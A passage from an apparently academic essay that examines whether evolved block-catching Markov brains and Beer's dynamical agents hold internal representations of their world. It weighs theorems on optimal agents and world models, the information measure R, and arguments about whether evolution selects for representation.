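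After that first move, such an agent does not need to keep track of where it is, so its R can be zero even though its sensors show nothing and there is a great deal to know. A low R therefore does not rule out knowledge of the world's dynamics, even when the world is partly hidden.

The result also depends on defining the goals by the true states of the world. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For instance, an agent that always receives the same observation could not fail at any achievable goal about its observations. Adding a penalty for slowness might make the theorem false, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

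### Agents with a single goal

A block-catching brain has only one goal, so a third theorem seems closer to its situation. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider an agent that maximises a single reward, such as a score for being in certain states. The environment has n states and m actions. The agent sees the full state, has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state.

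Harwood and colleagues treat the environment itself as unknown, with every possible set of transition probabilities equally likely. They then ask how much an observer learns about it on being told which policy is optimal. The answer is exactly

$$I(X:\Pi) = n\log_2 m \text{ bits}$$

where X is the environment and Π the optimal policy.

The proof uses a symmetry among the mⁿ possible policies. If one policy is optimal in an environment, swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever a second policy would act differently makes the second policy optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the optimal policy narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, and the logarithm of mⁿ is n log m.

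With three states and two actions, there are eight policies, so the optimal one provides 3 bits of information about the environment. But describing the environment fully takes 12 independent probabilities. Writing down the optimal policy takes exactly 3 bits, one for the best action in each state. A lookup table can hold this information, but it can't be used to predict what any action would do. Harwood and colleagues therefore make no claim about the form an internal model must take.

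Their mutual information also differs from R in that it is taken over different possible worlds, rather than over different moments in a single world. It can therefore include knowledge of dynamics even when the agent sees the full state.

The assumptions of the three recent theorems compare with the block-catching task as follows:

| Assumption | Which theorems need it | Does it hold for a block-catching brain? |
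|---|---|---|
| Finite world with unchanging laws | all three | Yes |
| Agent sees the full state | Richens and colleagues, Harwood and colleagues | No, the sensors often leave size and side open and never show direction |
| Every state can be reached from every other | Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes | No, blocks only fall and never change size |
| Agent does well at many different goals | Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes | No, it has one goal and no input for setting another |
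| Agent has no memory | Harwood and colleagues | No, the task requires memory |
| Only one policy is optimal | Harwood and colleagues, in almost all environments | No, an agent can catch the same block by several routes |

So none of these theorems shows whether a block-catching brain contains a model of its world's dynamics. The perfect brain whose rules Marstaller and colleagues published relies on how blocks move, since acting on a stored signal helps only because blocks keep sliding in the same direction. But a rule that works well in one world need not contain any information about what would have happened after a different move.

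One could bring Markov brains closer to meeting the theorems' conditions by evolving them with an extra input that sets the goal, such as catching the large blocks instead of the small ones. Kirkpatrick's tests of generalisation changed the blocks but not the goal. Even a brain that could switch between goals would be far from handling the long sequences of subgoals that Richens and colleagues require.

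### Beer's agents without stored symbols

Beer's work on the circles and diamonds raises a different objection, that one can explain an agent's success without mentioning any internal model. His analysis treats the network, body and falling object as a single system of equations. According to Clark, one of the most useful views of this system combined the object's height, its horizontal position relative to the agent and the output of one neuron.

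In *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on Beer's 2003 paper, De Pinedo and Noble say that Beer's close examination of the network found no circle or diamond detectors and nothing resembling a representation of either shape. They urge him to go further and give up the idea that knowledge is inside the agent at all, arguing that knowledge and meaning belong to the agent and its environment together. But they also think that equations are not enough, because it would be very hard to see from the equations alone that the system catches circles and avoids diamonds.

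Marstaller and colleagues can answer that Beer's task needed no memory, so the lack of representations there is weak evidence about harder tasks. They can also point out that R does not require a detector or a symbol. The nodes in Beer's network change gradually, so they keep some trace of earlier inputs, and the network's R would probably be above zero.

R could add to Beer's account of when the agent decides. According to Clark, Beer places the decision close to the moment of action because he looks for an irreversible commitment to one response. Clark objects that people often make a firm decision and later change it. Calculating R separately for each step would show how early the network carries information about the shape, whether or not it has committed to a response.

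Beer can accept all of this. In the abstract of the talk *Information and dynamics in brain-body-environment systems*, Beer describes information theory and dynamical systems theory as two mathematical lenses that can be applied to any system, rather than as rival accounts of cognition. In *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, Zednik (2011) also sees less conflict than first appears. He argues that Beer's analysis describes a mechanism whose working parts are spread across brain, body and environment, and that researchers may be able to look for representations in such mechanisms.

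But these replies do not show that the word "representation" explains anything that the equations leave out. Both sides could accept a positive R as a fact about Beer's network. R also measures only what is inside the agent. Van Dartel's reactive agents used their position relative to the block as a kind of memory, but that position is defined as part of the environment when R is calculated. If de Pinedo and Noble are right that knowledge belongs to the whole system, R measures only the part of it that is in the brain.

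### Does evolution favour representation?

Arnold, Suzuki and Arita (2015), in *Selection for Representation in Higher-Order Adaptation*, agree that minds contain representations but argue that artificial evolution does not generally produce them. By representation they mean that individual parts of a brain correspond to individual parts of the environment. They call this correspondence "specific" if one can say what each part is for, and "fuzzy" if every part helps handle many things.

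They argue that selection acts on behaviour, and that many different internal structures produce the same behaviour. Selection therefore does not favour structures whose parts correspond to the world. It may even work against them, because they often need extra machinery.

This changes if the world varies and the agent has to learn. Arnold and colleagues compare such an environment to a picture made of three overlapping shapes. One brain reproduces the picture with three matching shapes, and another with four square tiles. Both work equally well as long as the picture stays the same. If one of the shapes moves, the first brain only has to move its matching shape, while the second has to cut up its tiles and rebuild much of the picture. Selection for learning therefore favours the first brain, even though the two behaved identically before the change.

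To test this, they evolved neural networks to collect food. In one condition, they randomised which movement each output of the network produced, so every new agent had to learn to control its body. In the other, the mapping from outputs to movements was fixed and the networks had no means of learning. The networks that had to learn used fewer neurons to control behaviour, and their structure varied less between runs. Individual neurons specialised in particular choices, such as whether to step forward or turn left. The connections from the left and right halves of the visual input also mirrored each other, which they did not in the other networks.

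This supports the argument, but the networks in the second condition lacked both a need to learn and the machinery for it. Evolving networks that had the machinery but no need to learn would show whether selection for learning caused the difference.

Marstaller and colleagues have a good reply to the general claim. Arnold and colleagues define learning so broadly that it includes any memory that affects behaviour, however brief. In the block-catching task, the right response to a sensor reading often depends on earlier readings, so the task selects for learning in this sense. If Markov brains evolve representations there, that is consistent with the argument.

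The reply is less complete for representations that form during an agent's life, the kind Marstaller and colleagues say they found. Arnold and colleagues reserve the term "mental representation" for these and argue that they evolve through selection for second-order learning, in which experience changes how the agent learns. Their example is a rat that explores a maze with three routes to food. When the rat later finds the shortest route blocked, it goes straight to the best remaining one. One observation is enough to change its behaviour correctly because it has already learned the maze's layout.

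Even this definition might include a Markov brain if read literally. In the published rules, a signal stored in node 6 determines what a later signal from the third sensor does to node 4, so one experience changes the effect of another. But if a few gates are enough to meet the definition, it doesn't distinguish a block-catching brain from a rat with a map of its maze.

The two groups also mean different things by representation. R counts information in any form, including a bit that exists only as the XOR of two nodes, whereas Arnold and colleagues are interested in how the brain is organised. The representation matrix comes closer to their idea, because a node that carries a single feature is an example of specific correspondence. Some nodes in evolved Markov brains mainly carry one feature, but others carry several, so a high R is compatible with the fuzzy organisation that Arnold and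 colleagues expect from artificial evolution.

Their experiment also suggests how one might use R to measure knowledge of dynamics. In the block-catching task, the command 01 always moves the agent right, so a brain never has to find out what its commands do. One could reverse the commands in a random half of the trials and add a feature to E for whether they are reversed. A newly started agent could not tell this from any single sensor reading. It would have to move, see how its view of the block changed, and remember the result. R for this feature would measure what the brain had learned during the trial about the effects of its commands.
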